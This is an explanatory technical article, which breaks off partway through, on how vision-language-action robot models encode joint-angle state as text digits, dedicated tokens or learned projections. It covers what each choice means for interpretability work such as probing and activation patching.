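# Robot joint states in vision-language-action models: text numbers or continuous projections, and what each means for interpretability

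## What is robot state, and why is it an unusual input for a vision-language model?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, a written instruction and, in most designs, the robot's readings of its own body, and it outputs movements. Roboticists call these readings proprioceptive state, or just state. They include joint angles, how far the gripper is open, and where the hand is. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on large collections of images and text to respond to both in words, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The VLM's original training did not cover joint angles, so whoever designs a VLA has to decide how to feed them in.

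### One arm at one moment

The UR5e, a six-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper, is one of the robots that the company Physical Intelligence used to train π0, its first general-purpose robot model. *π0* (2024) describes a set-up with one camera on the arm's wrist and another looking over its shoulder. Each time the model runs, it receives two images, an instruction such as "pick up the napkin", and seven numbers, one per joint and one for the gripper. The numbers might be 0.31, −1.42, 1.77, −1.90, −1.55, 0.08 and 0.95 (invented figures, with the angles in radians). The model then generates a chunk of 50 future actions. The arm carries out the first 16, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the model receives new images and seven new numbers.

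Seven numbers is a small state. The household robots in *π0.5* (2025), the follow-up to π0, have two arms, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down, so their state has 18 or 19 numbers. *VLA Foundry* (2026), which describes a software framework for training such models, lists joint positions, joint velocities and the position and rotation of the hand as typical fields, all joined into one vector. State can also include information that isn't about the body. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, used a 16-number vector that includes the position of the robot's base in the room, and they warn against interpreting the vector's effect as pure feedback from the motors.

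Engineers who want one model to work on many robots usually fix the vector's length and fill the unused slots with zeros. π0 has 18 slots, and the more recent model described in *Rho* (2026) allows up to 32. The same slot can then mean different things on different robots. For example, the seventh can hold the gripper on a UR5e and the seventh joint on a Franka arm, whose state has eight numbers.

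Before feeding state to the model, engineers normalise it by rescaling each dimension so that its usual range in the training data becomes a standard range, commonly −1 to 1. *π0.5* does this for actions, using the 1st and 99th percentiles of each dimension to set the scale separately for every dataset. If engineers normalise state the same way, a value of zero means the midpoint of the range the robot used in that dataset rather than a joint angle of zero, and the same physical angle can become different numbers in two datasets. Converting the network's input back to degrees therefore requires the dataset's statistics.

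### What the network does with its inputs

All the models here are built on transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. Robotics papers use the term more loosely for any position in the input sequence, whether it holds a piece of text, an image patch or a vector of joint angles. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it (2,048 numbers in the larger part of π0). Text tokens get their embeddings from a lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry, and language training sets the table's values. Image patches get theirs from a vision encoder.

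The embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer layers (18 in π0), each with two main parts. Attention lets each position in the sequence collect information from other positions, using weights that the network computes for each input. A feedforward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector at each position, which starts as the token's embedding. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream, and it is usually the first place they look for where a model represents the elbow angle.

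Two standard methods for studying how a network handles robot state are probing and activation patching. A probe is a simple model, often linear, trained to predict a quantity from the network's internal activations. If a probe recovers the elbow angle at layer 10, the information is present there, although the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the network once with the gripper open and once with it closed, copies the activations at a chosen place from the first run into the second, and checks whether the actions change.

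In many recent VLAs, the final movements come from an action expert, a smaller set of transformer weights separate from the VLM, so state can be fed to either one. The action expert turns random noise into a chunk of smooth, continuous actions over a few steps while attending to the VLM's tokens. In π0, the VLM is PaliGemma, an open-source model with 3 billion parameters. The action expert adds 300 million parameters, which are initialized randomly, and interacts with the VLM only through attention.

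### Why joint readings are a special case

Zhao and colleagues point out that a VLM has been pretrained at scale on vision and language, but not on proprioceptive state. Text on the web contains plenty of numbers, but presumably too few examples of an arm's joint readings paired with what the arm did next to be useful.

Robot training has to supply that through imitation. It adjusts the network's weights to make the actions in recorded demonstrations more probable, given the images, the instruction and the state. The VLM's pretrained weights have to change too. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 0% performance when those weights were frozen and only the new robot-specific ones were trained. The test covered control as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from the joint readings.

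Adding new weights can also make a model worse at following instructions. Driess and colleagues found that this happens when the training signal from a randomly initialised action expert flows back into the VLM. In one of their examples, π0 is told to put a spoon in a bin but picks up a piece of trash instead. This result concerns the action expert, not the much smaller state projections, but it explains why designers think hard before attaching anything new to a pretrained network.

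State is also unusual because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it is the only input in the same continuous physical space as the output. The current joint angles are usually close to the next ones, so for a robot that takes target positions as commands, repeating the present reading is already a decent guess at the next action. Several studies in their survey warn that a model can come to rely on this shortcut and neglect the cameras. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) adds that joints differ from robot to robot, so a model that depends on them may transfer badly to a new body. Leaving state out altogether is therefore a serious option, and some designers have done so.

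### The ways in

For those who do want state, Driess and colleagues list three forms.

With text-number encoding, software sorts each normalised value into one of a fixed number of equal bins, often 256, and writes the bin's number into the prompt in ordinary digits. *Qwen-VLA* gives this example: "state: [34, 128, 67, 200, 55, 12, 88] pick up the bowl". This encoding needs no new weights. Of the five designs that Zhao and colleagues built and compared, it is the only one whose state tokens go through the same embedding space as language.

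Dedicated-token encoding also sorts values into bins, but it gives each bin its own vocabulary entry, with an embedding that is either new or reused from another token. Continuous projection uses a small learned network, often a single linear map, to turn the whole state vector into one embedding without binning the values.

Both basic ideas, discrete tokens and projected vectors, are older than today's VLAs. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato, a single network that handled text, video games and a robot arm, put sensor values into discrete tokens. A year later Google's PaLM-E projected state vectors into the embedding space of a language model, so that a vector could stand in a sentence where a word would otherwise go. (Danny Driess, the first author of PaLM-E, is also the first author of the 2025 paper with the three options.)

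Models from 2024 and 2025 cover nearly all the options for handling robot state. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source model that takes one image and an instruction but no state, and lists proprioceptive input only as future work. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, that adds state input. *SmolVLA* (2025) presents a deliberately small model, and *GR00T N1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots.

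| Model | What the state becomes | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| *π0* | One embedding, through a linear projection | Action expert |
| *OpenVLA* | Nothing: the model takes no state | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT, from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* | An embedding, through a two-layer network | Language model's input sequence |
| *GR00T N1* | An embedding, through a small network for each type of robot | Action module |
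| *π0.5* | Numbers written as text | VLM's prompt |
| *SmolVLA* | One embedding, through a linear layer | VLM's input sequence |

As described in *GR00T N1*, the model's VLM receives only images and a text description of the task. The state embedding goes to the action head, a diffusion transformer that generates the actions and attends to the VLM's output. Nothing passes from the diffusion transformer back to the VLM while the model computes an action. So if a researcher probes the VLM and finds joint angles, the probe has picked up what the cameras show of the arm, because the VLM doesn't receive the joint readings. Zhao and colleagues also place the state at the action head, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Think Proprioceptively* that GR00T N1 projects it into the VLM's feature space.

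Much the same is true of π0, but for a subtler reason. Its image, word and state tokens share one attention mechanism, but a mask stops the images and words from attending to the state. Its designers wanted to keep the VLM's inputs close to its pretraining inputs. According to the appendix of *π0*, the state goes to the action expert, which has separate weights and narrower embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The main text is less exact. It mentions a projection into "the same embedding space as the language tokens", which could suggest that the state joins the words. In π0.5, by contrast, the digits are in the prompt, and prompt and image tokens attend to each other, so the joint readings can affect the residual stream at every image patch.

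π0 and SmolVLA both use continuous projections of robot state, and they compute them in similar ways. But SmolVLA passes the resulting vector through the language model's own layers and π0 does not, so for interpretability the two belong together at most partly, even though both are labeled "continuous".

### What the newest models do

Physical Intelligence has changed how it represents robot state twice. π0 used a projection, while π0.5 and π0.6 used text. The company's researchers then wanted to give the model a memory. According to *MEM* (2026), writing out a series of past states as text would have taken a very large number of tokens, so they switched to a linear projection that turns each state into one token.

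Zhao and colleagues needed about 66 text tokens to represent one 16-number state. At that rate, the 18 time steps in the longest memory that *MEM* reports would take nearly 1,200 tokens, compared with 18 using the projection.

π0.7 came out in April 2026 and is the latest model that Physical Intelligence lists by name. It keeps the linear projection, for past and present states alike. This is not a return to π0, because the projected state now enters the VLM backbone, where π0 had sent it to the action expert. *Rho*, from September 2026, does follow the π0 pattern: its state stays out of the VLM's sequence and reaches the action expert through a linear projection.

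*MEM* justifies the switch to projections by the number of tokens, not by better control or easier interpretation. A company that needs only the current state could reasonably keep writing it as text, and the popularity of projections in 2026 is weak evidence that text numbers were a bad idea.

### Familiar tokens, unfamiliar vectors

The choice of encoding affects what interpretability researchers have to work with. The digits 128 in π0.5's prompt have embeddings from language training, which has associated them with an order and a size, and very likely with much that is unrelated to robot joints. A projected state vector has no entry in the vocabulary, nobody can read it as a word or a number, and the projection that produces it has learned from robot data alone.

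Researchers have little experience with either kind. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines whether VLAs represent physical quantities as straight directions in their activation space, and calls VLAs a "largely unexplored architectural setting". Interpretability researchers have studied this idea mostly in language models. The 128 in the prompt marks the middle of one joint's normalised range on one kind of robot, a meaning it doesn't have in ordinary language. Text numbers may still be easier to start with, because the existing tools were developed on text. It is unclear whether a familiar-looking number token is more informative to an interpreter than an unfamiliar vector, or mainly makes a wrong reading easier to believe.

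## How is a joint angle written as text tokens?

π0.5 is the best-documented case of text-number encoding because Physical Intelligence has published its code in a repository called openpi. A few lines in the repository's tokenizer file turn joint readings into text. A user's copy of that file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, s3y's *tokenizer.py*, contains every step from the normalised value to the tokens.

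Suppose the base joint of a UR5e mostly stays between −90° and 90° in the training data and is now at 33.3°. These figures are invented.

### From an angle to a bin

openpi first rescales the angle. For each joint it takes two numbers from the dataset, the 1st percentile (q01) and the 99th percentile (q99), and computes

x = 2 × (angle − q01) / (q99 − q01) − 1

If the percentiles are −90° and 90°, 33.3° becomes 0.37. The code applies this rule to state as well as actions. For the older π0, openpi instead subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so 0.37 usually stands for a different angle in each model.

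The software then cuts the range from −1 to 1 into 256 equal bins and numbers them from 0 to 255. For any value inside the range, the bin index is

b = ⌊128 × (x + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 0.37 this gives 128 × 1.37 = 175.36, so the value falls in bin 175. Each bin is 1/128 wide, or about 0.0078 in normalised units. On this joint that comes to 0.70°, and bin 175 covers everything from 33.05° to 33.75°.

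The prompt doesn't show movement within a bin. With the arm stretched out to 85 cm, turning the base by one bin moves the hand about a centimetre, and the hand can move nearly that far without changing the text. The cameras may still pick up the movement. The precision depends on the dataset. If the same joint had covered only 40° in training, each bin would be 0.16° wide.

Driess and colleagues number the bins from 1 when they describe text state, which would make our value 176. The code numbers them from 0, so anyone building inputs for the released model by hand needs to count from 0.

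### From a bin to a prompt

Next, the software writes each index in ordinary decimal digits, joins the numbers with spaces and inserts them in a fixed template:

`Task: {instruction}, State: {numbers};`
`Action: `

It also tidies the instruction by replacing underscores and line breaks with spaces. Suppose the UR5e's seven normalised values are 0.37, −0.12, 0.56, −0.80, 0.00, −0.95 and 0.99. The prompt is then

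`Task: pick up the napkin, State: 175 112 199 25 128 6 254;`
`Action: `

This string doesn't name the joints, so the model has to learn from robot data that the first number is the base and the last is the gripper. openpi pads the state vector with zeros only after it has built the prompt, so a robot whose state has seven numbers gets just those seven in its text.

Two settings can keep some or all of the state out of the prompt, so both are worth checking before interpreting a checkpoint. One is a switch for discrete state input. When it is off, the tokenizer receives no state and produces a plain instruction in the π0 format. The other is the maximum prompt length, which defaults to 48 tokens in the tokenizer. If a prompt is too long, the software logs a warning and cuts off the end. The state comes after the instruction, so the last joints are among the first things cut. A robot with many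 joints needs more than 48 tokens for its state alone, so a π0.5 configuration has to raise the limit.

### From digits to embeddings

PaliGemma's tokenizer processes the finished prompt like any other text. It splits numbers into single digits, so the 175 in the prompt becomes four tokens: a space, a 1, a 7 and a 5. The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding table. The table has no row for 175, so the model has to combine the three digits into a value in its later layers. How language models do this is a separate research topic.

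Ten embedding rows for the digits and one for a separator are enough to write nearly every joint reading of every robot. Each digit has the same embedding in every joint's reading and in every place of the number. On the example joint, a 1 in the hundreds place is worth 70° and a 1 in the units place 0.7°, but both start from the same embedding. The readings 125 and 215 are 63° apart but consist of the same three embeddings, so only the order of the tokens distinguishes them.

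In an ordinary language model, each token can attend only to the tokens before it, so the network processes the 1 in 175 without access to the 7 and the 5. In π0.5, the prompt and image tokens all attend to each other, so the model could combine the digits into the value 175 at any of the digits, at the separator, or at an image patch. A researcher used to language models would probably look for the value at the last digit first, but there is less reason to expect it there in π0.5.

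The digits are also only input. openpi builds the same kind of prompt for models that produce their actions as discrete tokens, and the training loss for those models excludes the prompt. Robot training therefore never directly trains such a model to predict the next digit of a joint reading, and the digits influence training only through their effect on the actions.

### Counting the tokens

Driess and colleagues calculate that a tokenizer like this one uses up to ⌊log₁₀(n) + 2⌋ tokens per value, where n is the number of bins. With 256 bins, the maximum is four tokens, three for the digits and one for the separator. The UR5e prompt above uses 25 tokens for its seven values, three fewer than the maximum of 28, because the values 25 and 6 have fewer than three digits.

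Zhao and colleagues needed roughly 66 tokens for a 16-number state, slightly more than the formula's maximum of 64 (16 × 4), probably because their figure includes some of the template. If all 16 values had three digits, the word "State" and its colon would make up the difference. More typically, some values are shorter. An index has 2.57 digits on average across all 256 bins, which gives about 57 tokens for 16 values, and the template's fixed words and punctuation add roughly ten more. Both totals are close to the reported figure.

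### Small movements, large changes in the text

A joint angle changes smoothly, but its digits don't. Here are some values on the example joint:

| Normalised value | Angle | Bin index | Characters in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.20 | −108.0° | −1 | minus sign, 1 |
| −0.22 | −19.8° | 99 | 9, 9 |
| −0.215 | −19.4° | 100 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.37 | 33.3° | 175 | 1, 7, 5 |
| 0.56 | 50.4° | 199 | 1, 9, 9 |
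| 0.57 | 51.3° | 200 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1.20 | 108.0° | 255 | 2, 5, 5 |

When the joint turns from 50.4° to 51.3°, the index goes from 199 to 200 and every digit changes. A 70° turn that takes the index from 155 to 255 changes only the first digit. So the number of tokens that differ between two prompts is a poor measure of how far the robot has moved.

Such jumps are unusual. Of the 255 steps between neighbouring bins, 230 change only the last digit. Another 22 change two digits, one (199 to 200) changes all three, and two (9 to 10 and 99 to 100) add a digit. During a slow movement, the text therefore changes in an orderly way most of the time, with an occasional break that corresponds to nothing physical. If a model's actions or activations jump at 50.6° on this joint, where 199 turns into 200, the decimal notation is a more likely cause than anything in the task.

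The change in length between 99 and 100 causes more trouble for interpretability. When the first joint passes −19.7°, its number gains a digit and every later token shifts one position, including the numbers for joints that haven't moved. Short numbers are common, since the bins below 100 make up 39% of the range. In activation patching, the same position in two runs may therefore belong to two different joints, so the researcher has to choose pairs of prompts with matching lengths or align the digits by hand.

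Both problems come from writing numbers in decimal and using a tokenizer that splits them into digits. Some tokenizers keep numbers of up to three digits whole. With these, 199 and 200 would be two different tokens, and every number in that range would take one token regardless of how many digits it has.

### Readings outside the range

The percentiles deliberately exclude the extremes, so some readings fall outside −1 to 1. The code puts any value at or above 1 into bin 255, along with ordinary readings near the top of the range, but it gives any value below −1 the index −1, which appears in the prompt as a minus sign and a 1. The Stanford-hosted documentation for mstar, a reimplementation of π0.5, describes the same behaviour and notes that the π0.5 code in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, bins values the same way.

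The asymmetry looks like a side effect of the binning function rather than a design decision. It does mean that there are 257 possible strings for 256 bins. The index −1 isn't especially rare either: by the definition of a percentile, about one training reading in a hundred falls below the lower limit for each joint, more than the average bin receives. (The share can be smaller for a gripper that spends much of its time fully closed, because many readings then sit exactly on the limit.)

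The string "-1" means that a joint's value is lower than almost all of its values in training, but not how much lower, since normalised values of −1.01 and −3 both produce the same text. The upper end has no equivalent string, so 255 can mean either a normal reading or one far out of range. It would also be easy to confuse the string "-1" with the normalised value −1, which goes into bin 0.

If a joint never moved in the dataset, its two percentiles are equal, and the code adds one millionth to their difference to avoid dividing by zero. Even a tiny deviation from the constant value then produces a very large positive or negative normalised number, which is written in the text as 255 or −1.

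### A conflicting account of π0.5

mstar's documentation has a different account of what happens after binning. According to its page on tokenization, mstar maps each bin to a token ID near the start of the vocabulary, and π0.5 itself reuses those "bottom-of-vocab tokens" for the state. If that were right, 0.37 would become one token, with an embedding taken from whatever entry happened to have that ID. The digits 1, 7 and 5 would never appear, and the question of what language training taught the model about numbers would hardly arise.

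The openpi code shows that the released model uses digits. The code converts each index to a decimal string, puts the string in the prompt and runs the whole prompt through the text tokenizer. No step turns an index directly into a token ID. Zhao and colleagues' count supports this, because they used π0.5's own text entry for the state and it took 66 tokens, whereas one ID per bin would have taken 16. The released weights are also available through LeRobot, whose model card, *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, describes the implementation as following openpi's reference code.

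mstar's page seems to be wrong about a smaller point as well. It describes openpi's PaliGemma tokenizer as converting instructions to lower case, which in s3y's copy happens only in the tokenizers for other models. The statement about low token IDs may be left over from an early version of the software. Either way, a researcher who runs π0.5 through a reimplementation should print the token IDs before drawing conclusions about digits.

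### One token per bin

The scheme in mstar's description does exist elsewhere, as dedicated-token encoding. It removes the digit boundaries and the variable length, and it uses seven tokens for the UR5e instead of up to 28. The tokens' meaning at the start of robot training depends on where their embeddings come from.

Driess and colleagues tested a version in which the embeddings start out random. Binning works as before, but index 175 becomes a special token instead of three digits. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so at the start bin 175 is no more similar to bin 176 than to bin 3. The text version starts with more structure, since 175 and 176 share two of their three digits. With random embeddings, the model has to learn the order of the bins entirely from demonstrations, in which neighbouring bins tend to go with similar actions.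 Driess and colleagues found this version worse for control than text or a continuous projection. Its advantage for interpretability is that any order among the trained embeddings must have come from robot training.

Wang and colleagues instead reuse entries that already exist. Their model, ThinkProprio, is built around Florence-2-Large, a VLM from Microsoft. They clip each normalised value to the range from −3 to 3 and compute

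b = ⌊(x + 3) / 6 × 255⌋

For 0.37 this is 3.37 / 6 × 255 = 143.2, so the bin is 143. The token ID is then

ID = V − 1 − b

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The value 0.37 gets the ID V − 144, the 144th entry from the end. As the joint value rises, the ID moves backwards through the vocabulary, one entry per bin.

The bins are three times as wide as openpi's in normalised units (0.0235 against 0.0078), but not necessarily in degrees. The range from −3 to 3 suggests that values are measured in standard deviations from the mean, and for a joint with a standard deviation of 30° a bin would again be about 0.7° wide. Because the formula multiplies by 255 rather than 256, the top bin holds only values of 3 and above. Values are clipped in the same way at both ends, so no string like "-1" can occur. In the real-world tests, the UR3 arm's state has 16 numbers, but two are padding and always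 zero, so two of its 16 tokens never change.

The practice of using entries from the end of the vocabulary comes from how robot models output actions. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, OpenVLA sorts each action value into a bin and writes the bin as one of the last 256 token IDs. openpi does something similar for models with discrete action tokens, but skips the last 128 entries because PaliGemma uses them as special tokens.

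Wang and colleagues call their state tokens "VLM-vocabulary tokens" and stress that they use the same lookup table as text and add no new embeddings. This is accurate, but the model doesn't receive the number as written digits, so "143" appears nowhere in its input. Wang and colleagues describe the IDs as aliases, and they number them backwards from the end of the vocabulary so that the state tokens don't collide with the words in their prompts.

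The pretrained meaning of a state token in ThinkProprio therefore depends on what the last 256 entries of Florence-2's vocabulary were for, which remains unclear. If the VLM rarely or never used them, their embeddings probably have little useful structure, and the method is close to starting from random vectors. But Florence-2 also has special tokens for image coordinates, which it uses to write an object's location in an image. If those are at the end of the vocabulary, neighbouring joint bins start with the embeddings of neighbouring image positions. The tokens would then have had an order before robot training began, and a probe that found an order afterwards could be detecting the geometry of images as much as that of the arm.

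## How does a learned projection turn the same angles into one embedding?

A continuous projection multiplies the normalised joint values by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant vector, and passes the result to the transformer as a single token:

h = Wq + b

Here q is the state vector, with one normalised value per dimension, and h is the embedding. The matrix W has one column for each state value and one row for each embedding dimension, and the bias b is a vector as long as h. Driess and colleagues call this an "affine projection", the exact term for a linear map plus a constant, but most robotics papers just call it linear.

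In a copy of openpi's π0 code on Hugging Face, this layer maps the state vector, padded to 32 numbers, to the 1,024 numbers that the action expert needs. W therefore has 32,768 weights and b has 1,024, which together are about one in 100,000 of π0's parameters.

### A flat surface in a large space

Take a state with 16 values and a VLM with embeddings of 2,048 numbers, like PaliGemma. Written out column by column, the formula is

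h = b + q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + q₁₆w₁₆

where w₁ is the first column of W, and so on. If every value is zero, the embedding is simply b. Turning the first joint by 0.2 in normalised units adds 0.2w₁ to the embedding, whatever the other joints are doing. On the base joint of the UR5e example, that is the 18° turn from 33.3° to 51.3°, or from 175 to 200 in the text version.

As one joint moves through its range, the embedding moves along a straight line. Varying two joints moves it across a flat sheet, and varying 16 moves it across a flat 16-dimensional surface that contains the embedding of every state the robot could report. The state causes no variation in the other 2,032 dimensions until the transformer's layers add some.

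Real states may fill only part of this surface. The 16 numbers that Zhao and colleagues use by default include two quaternions. Each quaternion describes a rotation with four numbers whose squares add up to one, so it can vary in only three independent ways. The whole state can therefore vary in at most 14.

If a model with a memory, such as the one in *MEM*, uses the same W and b for two successive states, the bias cancels and the difference between their embeddings is W times the change in joint positions. Each joint's movement is therefore represented along the same column of W as its position.

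The columns start out nearly perpendicular because their initial values are random, but training can push them closer together. Suppose the columns for the shoulder and elbow end up equally long and 60° apart, with all the others perpendicular to them. A researcher who measures how far the embedding extends along the shoulder's column then also picks up half of the elbow's value. With the shoulder at −0.12 and the elbow at 0.56, the measurement gives −0.12 + 0.28 = 0.16, which has the wrong sign.

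Different robots can also share a column. If the seventh slot holds the gripper on a UR5e and a joint on a Franka arm, w₇ represents both, and the later layers must distinguish the robots using the images or the other values.

### Getting the angles back

Solving for all the joints at once removes the overlap. If the columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, then

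q = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(h − b)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This returns the original state exactly. Sixteen random columns in 2,048 dimensions are practically certain to be independent, and training is unlikely to make them exactly dependent. For the base joint, the formula gives back 0.37, or 33.3°, whereas the text gives only the 0.7° bin that contains it.

The embedding has some rounding error because openpi by default runs π0's transformer in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits of each number. But the errors are spread over 1,024 dimensions and should mostly cancel, so the recovered angle should still be much more precise than a bin.

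The projection itself doesn't clip readings outside the usual range, so −1.01 and −3 produce different embeddings, while openpi's text encoding writes both as "-1". Values like these are routine for π0, which normalises state using the mean and standard deviation. A policy may still respond badly to a value far from anything in its training data, even if the embedding represents that value perfectly.

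Because q can be recovered exactly from the embedding, the projection loses no information. The recovery itself has limited practical use, since anyone running the model already has q. Fine detail may still be hard for the network to use, because a turn as small as one text bin moves the embedding by less than a hundredth of the length of w₁.

The formula applies only to the input embedding. In the first layer, attention adds information from other positions, and the feedforward network then adds a nonlinear function of the result. Some of what they add points along the columns of W, so applying the formula after this layer gives the joint angles plus an error that depends on the images and the instruction. The sum still includes the original h, and the error may be small at first, but every layer adds more.

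If other tokens can attend to the state, they also receive joint information. Attention multiplies that information by further matrices, so an image patch's token generally won't encode the elbow angle along the elbow's column of W. A researcher needs a trained probe to read the angle there, as with joint states written as text.

### Why the columns have no link to words

Driess and colleagues point out that a projected state is completely new to the VLM and that its projection starts out random. W and the word-embedding table are separate sets of weights, and nothing in training pushes the elbow's column of W towards the embedding of "elbow" or of any digit.

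The columns of W are learned from the error in the model's predicted actions. In π0, this is the error the action expert makes when turning noise into movements. Driess and colleagues propose a training recipe that stops this error signal from reaching the VLM. A projection on the VLM's side therefore learns from a different task, in which the VLM predicts the same actions as discrete tokens. In some of their training examples, the model also predicts a written description of the robot's next step. Language can then have some influence on W, but only through the model's output, and this doesn't move any column towards a particular word embedding.

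Training runs with different random starts begin with different columns of W, and the later layers adapt to them. Two equally good policies could therefore represent the elbow along unrelated directions, so a direction from one model shouldn't be reused in another without checking. Reuse is safer between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint because they inherit the same W.

Separate runs that start from the same VLM may also learn similar columns, because its pretrained layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others, and training may move the columns towards those. This is less likely in π0, where the action expert that receives the state also starts out random. Two runs could use different directions but still arrange the joints in a similar way, which can be tested with little compute by measuring the angles between columns in each run and comparing them across runs.

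Even within one model, W embeds only the current joint state. π0's code projects the noisy actions with separate weights, so the elbow's current angle and its planned angle are initially embedded along unrelated directions.

### Adding a second layer

Some projections have two layers. Zhao and colleagues use

h = W₂ swish(W₁q + b₁) + b₂

where swish is a function applied to each number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Without it, the two layers would collapse into one linear map.

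Zhao and colleagues report that this adds 4.26 million parameters when the embedding has 2,048 numbers and 1.08 million when it has 1,024. They pad their 16 state values to 32, and the arithmetic agrees with both figures:

| Part of the projection | Width 2,048 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ (32 × width) | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| b₁ | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| W₂ (width × width) | 4,194,304 | 1,048,576 |
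| b₂ | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Total | 4,263,936 | 1,083,392 |

Without the padding, the totals would round to 4.23 and 1.07 million. Half of the weights in W₁ only multiply zeros, so they have no effect on the embedding. About 98% of the parameters in the wider version are in W₂, whose size doesn't depend on the number of joints.

The second layer bends the flat surface. The possible embeddings still form a surface with at most 16 dimensions, but the direction in which the elbow moves the embedding now depends on the positions of all the joints, including the elbow, so no single column gives that direction. A researcher can probably still recover the angles numerically, since there are 2,048 equations for 16 unknowns, but no single matrix is guaranteed to recover them exactly. A linear probe could come close if the surface bends only slightly.

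### Where the embedding enters

The same vector of angles has different effects depending on which part of the model receives it. In the VLM-side version that Zhao and colleagues tested, the state token follows the image and word tokens, and all of them attend to each other. In their action-side version, the state token comes just before the noisy actions in the action expert, where the actions can attend to it but the images and words can't.

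Zhao and colleagues measured the difference by running trained models with and without state on 180 matched inputs. With one state token on the VLM side, removing the state changed the activations at the image tokens by an average of 19.6% over the last six layers. It also redistributed 17.3% of the words' attention to image patches. Both effects grew towards the later layers. Removing state from the action side changed neither the activations nor the attention, as the attention mask guarantees.

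The 19.6% may partly reflect the method of removing the state, which replaced its embedding with zeros. A robot with every joint at zero would not have a zero embedding, because the biases would still contribute. The zero vector probably isn't the embedding of any possible state, so some of the change could be a response to an unfamiliar input.

Because the state enters through the action expert, the copy of openpi's code on Hugging Face processes the state token again at each of the ten steps that turn noise into movements. A researcher who patches the token's activations therefore has to repeat the change at every step. According to *π0*, the state can't attend to the noisy actions, so the software could compute the state's attention inputs once and reuse them. Both methods give the same result in normal use.

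Zhao and colleagues also built two larger designs. One gives the state its own stack of transformer layers, which adds 199 million parameters. The other adds 124 million parameters and uses the state to rescale and shift the activations in each layer of the action expert. This second design has no state token in the main sequence to probe, so a researcher looking for joint angles would have to study the scales and shifts.

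OpenTau, a codebase for training robot models, has a version of π0.5 with a setting that switches the state input between text and a continuous projection, which allows a direct comparison. In continuous mode, the model projects the padded state into the VLM's embedding space and adds it as one token that can attend to the images and the instruction. Continuous mode also ignores any text responses in the training data, so a fair comparison has to train both versions without them.

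### Between digits and a projection

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023), an encoding developed outside robotics, replaces every number in a text with the same special token and multiplies that token's embedding by the number. The multiplication amounts to a projection with a single column and no bias. Each number takes one token but keeps a continuous value. Seven joint angles would take seven tokens, with their embeddings all on one line through zero, and the model would have to tell the joints apart by their position in the sequence.

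Golkar and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to forecast temperatures at weather stations. xVal reached an error of 1.75 after 9 hours of training. The best alternative, which gave each of 28,800 possible numbers its own vocabulary entry, reached 2.14 after 19 hours. Writing numbers digit by digit gave an error of 73 after almost three days, although results varied enormously between runs. The comparison is weak evidence about text state in a VLA, because these models had no pretrained knowledge of numbers and had to produce numbers as well as read them, whereas a VLA only needs to read its joint angles.

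Multiplying an embedding by the value changes its length, but transformer layers usually rescale their inputs to a standard length first. Unless the model adds something else to the embedding beforehand, such as position information, the first layer can't distinguish 0.2 from 0.4. Later layers can, because the vector passed between layers keeps its original length. An ordinary projection largely avoids this problem because it adds a bias.

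FoNE, a 2025 method, keeps the length constant by using sines and cosines. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) explains that FoNE encodes a number at several frequencies based on powers of ten and adds the result to a trainable number token. Each frequency works like the hand of a clock. For the bin index 175, the hands with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 are at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.175 of a turn. Each increase of one bin moves them by 36°, 3.6° and 0.36°, so the step from 199 to 200 is no larger than any other, unlike in decimal text.

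*Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) briefly describes BitTokens, which instead put the number's binary floating-point code into one embedding. This would presumably bring back the sudden jumps, since a tiny change in value can flip many bits at once.

Sines and cosines also combine easily with a learned projection. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026), a paper on product recommendation, converts each price into sines and cosines of several frequencies and projects them to the language model's width. For a joint angle q, this would replace Wq with Wφ(q), where φ(q) is the vector of sines and cosines. High frequencies make small movements easier to detect. With a period of 0.1 in normalised units, moving the joint by one bin shifts the phase by 28°.

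*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) combines such waves with separate terms for a number's size and sign. One version replaces the number token with the result, while another keeps the ordinary text tokens and adds the numerical vector to them. A robot model built the second way could keep the pretrained embeddings of 1, 7 and 5 and still receive the exact value 0.37. A researcher would have to determine which of the two the policy was using.

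## Which encoding gives better robot control?

Text numbers and continuous projections lead to similar control in most tests. Where one does better, it is often hard to tell whether the encoding, the model's earlier training, or the point where the state enters the network made the difference. Leaving out the state often reduces performance only slightly. Dedicated tokens with random embeddings had the weakest result.

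### Three encodings on a real robot

Driess and colleagues compared text, dedicated tokens and a continuous projection on a real robot arm that clears a table. The robot sorts 12 objects into two containers, one for trash and one for dishes and utensils, and scores a point for each object it places correctly. Each policy had ten attempts. With their proposed training recipe, text and projected state both worked well, and randomly initialised dedicated tokens did worse.

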